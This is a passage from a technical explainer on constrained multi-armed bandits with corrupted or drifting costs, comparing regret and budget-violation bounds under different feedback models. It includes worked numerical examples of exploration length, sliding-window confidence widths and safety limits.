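The benchmark has to meet the budget only on average, but some policy must have a cost at least ρ below the budget in every round. If the learner sees costs only for the arm it pulls, that policy must be a single arm. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

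| Theorems | What the learner sees | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and 4.3 | Rewards and costs of all arms | $\sqrt T + C/\rho$ | $\sqrt T + C$ |
| 4.4 | Costs of all arms, reward of the arm pulled | $\sqrt{KT} + C/\rho$ | $\sqrt T + C$ |
| 5.2 and 5.3 | Reward and cost of the arm pulled | $KT^{\beta} + \sqrt{KT} + (C/\rho)\,T^{1-\beta}$ | $KT^{\beta} + \sqrt{KT} + KC$ |

If the learner knew *C*, it could widen its confidence intervals to allow for the changes. Stradi and colleagues assume it doesn't know *C*. Their learner uses ordinary intervals in an optimistic cost test and keeps only the policies that pass, so it may wrongly exclude the benchmark.

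When the learner sees all the costs, this error fades. After *t* rounds the changes distort each average by at most about *C*/*t*. A mixture therefore still passes the test if it gives the benchmark a weight of ρ/(ρ + 2*C*/*t*) and the strictly feasible policy the rest. With ρ = 0.3 and *C* = 60, the benchmark's weight is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.96 after 10,000. Adding up the amounts by which these weights fall short of 1 gives the term of order *C*/ρ in the regret. The learner also keeps a small probability on every arm, so that it can follow this mixture as it moves towards the benchmark. Theorem 4.4 uses the same argument, because the learner still sees every cost.

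If the learner sees results only for the arm it pulls, the distortion in that arm's average is *C* divided by the number of times it has been pulled. A few unusual rounds could make an arm's cost look too high, and the learner might then pull it so rarely that the error never fades. If rewards are fixed, the learner could still converge on the arms in the best policy and correct their averages, but changing rewards can keep it from pulling those arms.

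The algorithm therefore begins by pulling every arm about $T^\beta$ times, which takes about $KT^\beta$ rounds. This limits the distortion to about $C/T^\beta$ for every arm, including those it rarely pulls later. With three arms, a million rounds, *C* = 60 and ρ = 0.3, the two terms that depend on β are as follows.

| β | Rounds of exploration | Regret term from changing costs, $2CT^{1-\beta}/\rho$ |
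|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| 2/3 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 3/4 | 94,900 | 12,600 |

The best choice here is close to 2/3, but the user can't work that out without knowing *C*.

Exploration doesn't improve the violation bound, because violation depends only on the arms that the learner plays. If changing costs make a high-cost arm seem to fit the budget, the learner plays it, and each pull reduces the error. The errors add up to about *C* log T per arm with or without an exploration phase. Regret also depends on good arms that the learner isn't playing, and those are the arms that need forced pulls. The exploration phase also exceeds the budget. With β = 1/2 in the example, its 1,000 pulls of arm 3 alone produce a violation of about 400.

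With β = 1/2 the regret is of order $\sqrt T + C\sqrt T$, so the bound is trivial once $C$ reaches $\sqrt T$. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, but they haven't proved it. A proof would have to use both changing rewards and limited feedback, since regret of order $\sqrt T + C$ is possible if the learner sees every cost, or if the rewards change only a little.

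*C* can also be large when drift is slow. When arm 3's cost rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.9, *C* is 500 over 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T, although the path length stays at 0.17. These bounds therefore suit short disturbances better, while Si Salem's are better for gradual change, provided that signed violation is acceptable.

### When evidence about costs expires

None of these methods for changing costs keeps every round's policy within budget. With fixed costs, each observation of an arm remains valid for the rest of the run, but if costs drift, an arm that earlier observations showed to be within budget may now exceed it.

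Suppose a mean cost can move by at most *d* per round, and the learner averages its last *W* observations of an arm, one per round. The average may differ from the current mean through noise and through drift, so the interval needs a width of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta')}{W}} + \frac{dW}{2} .$$

A longer window reduces the first term but raises the second. With *d* = 0.0001, 10,000 rounds and a total failure probability of 0.05, the best window is about 1,430 rounds, and the width is 0.21. If arm 2's average cost is exactly 0.3, the upper bound on its cost is 0.51, so the learner can play it with probability at most 0.72 when mixing it with arm 1. With fixed costs, the learner could have played arm 2 alone after about 2,940 pulls. When costs change, the width stops shrinking, so the learner always leaves some budget unspent and its regret grows in proportion to T.

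The learner also has to keep testing arms. If it stops pulling arm 2, the upper bound rises by 0.0001 per round and returns to 1 after about 4,900 rounds. Si Salem objects to sliding windows and restarts because the learner must choose its schedule from an assumed rate of change, and performs worse if that assumption is wrong. A wrong assumption is more serious under a hard constraint, because a learner that assumes too small a *d* may exceed the budget without detecting it.

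If costs can change without limit, past observations don't restrict the next cost, so the learner can never give the unfamiliar arms a total probability above one third, the limit from the first round. Even that limit is safe only if arm 1's cost stays at 0.1. Ding and Lavaei's *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) assumes that the learner knows a limit on the total change, and it guarantees safety only in the long run. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) allows the safe actions to change completely from one round to the next, but its learner receives the new safe set before acting. A company that uses its current notifications as the safe arm doesn't have this advance information. It has records of how many customers opted out last year, but customers may be less patient next year.
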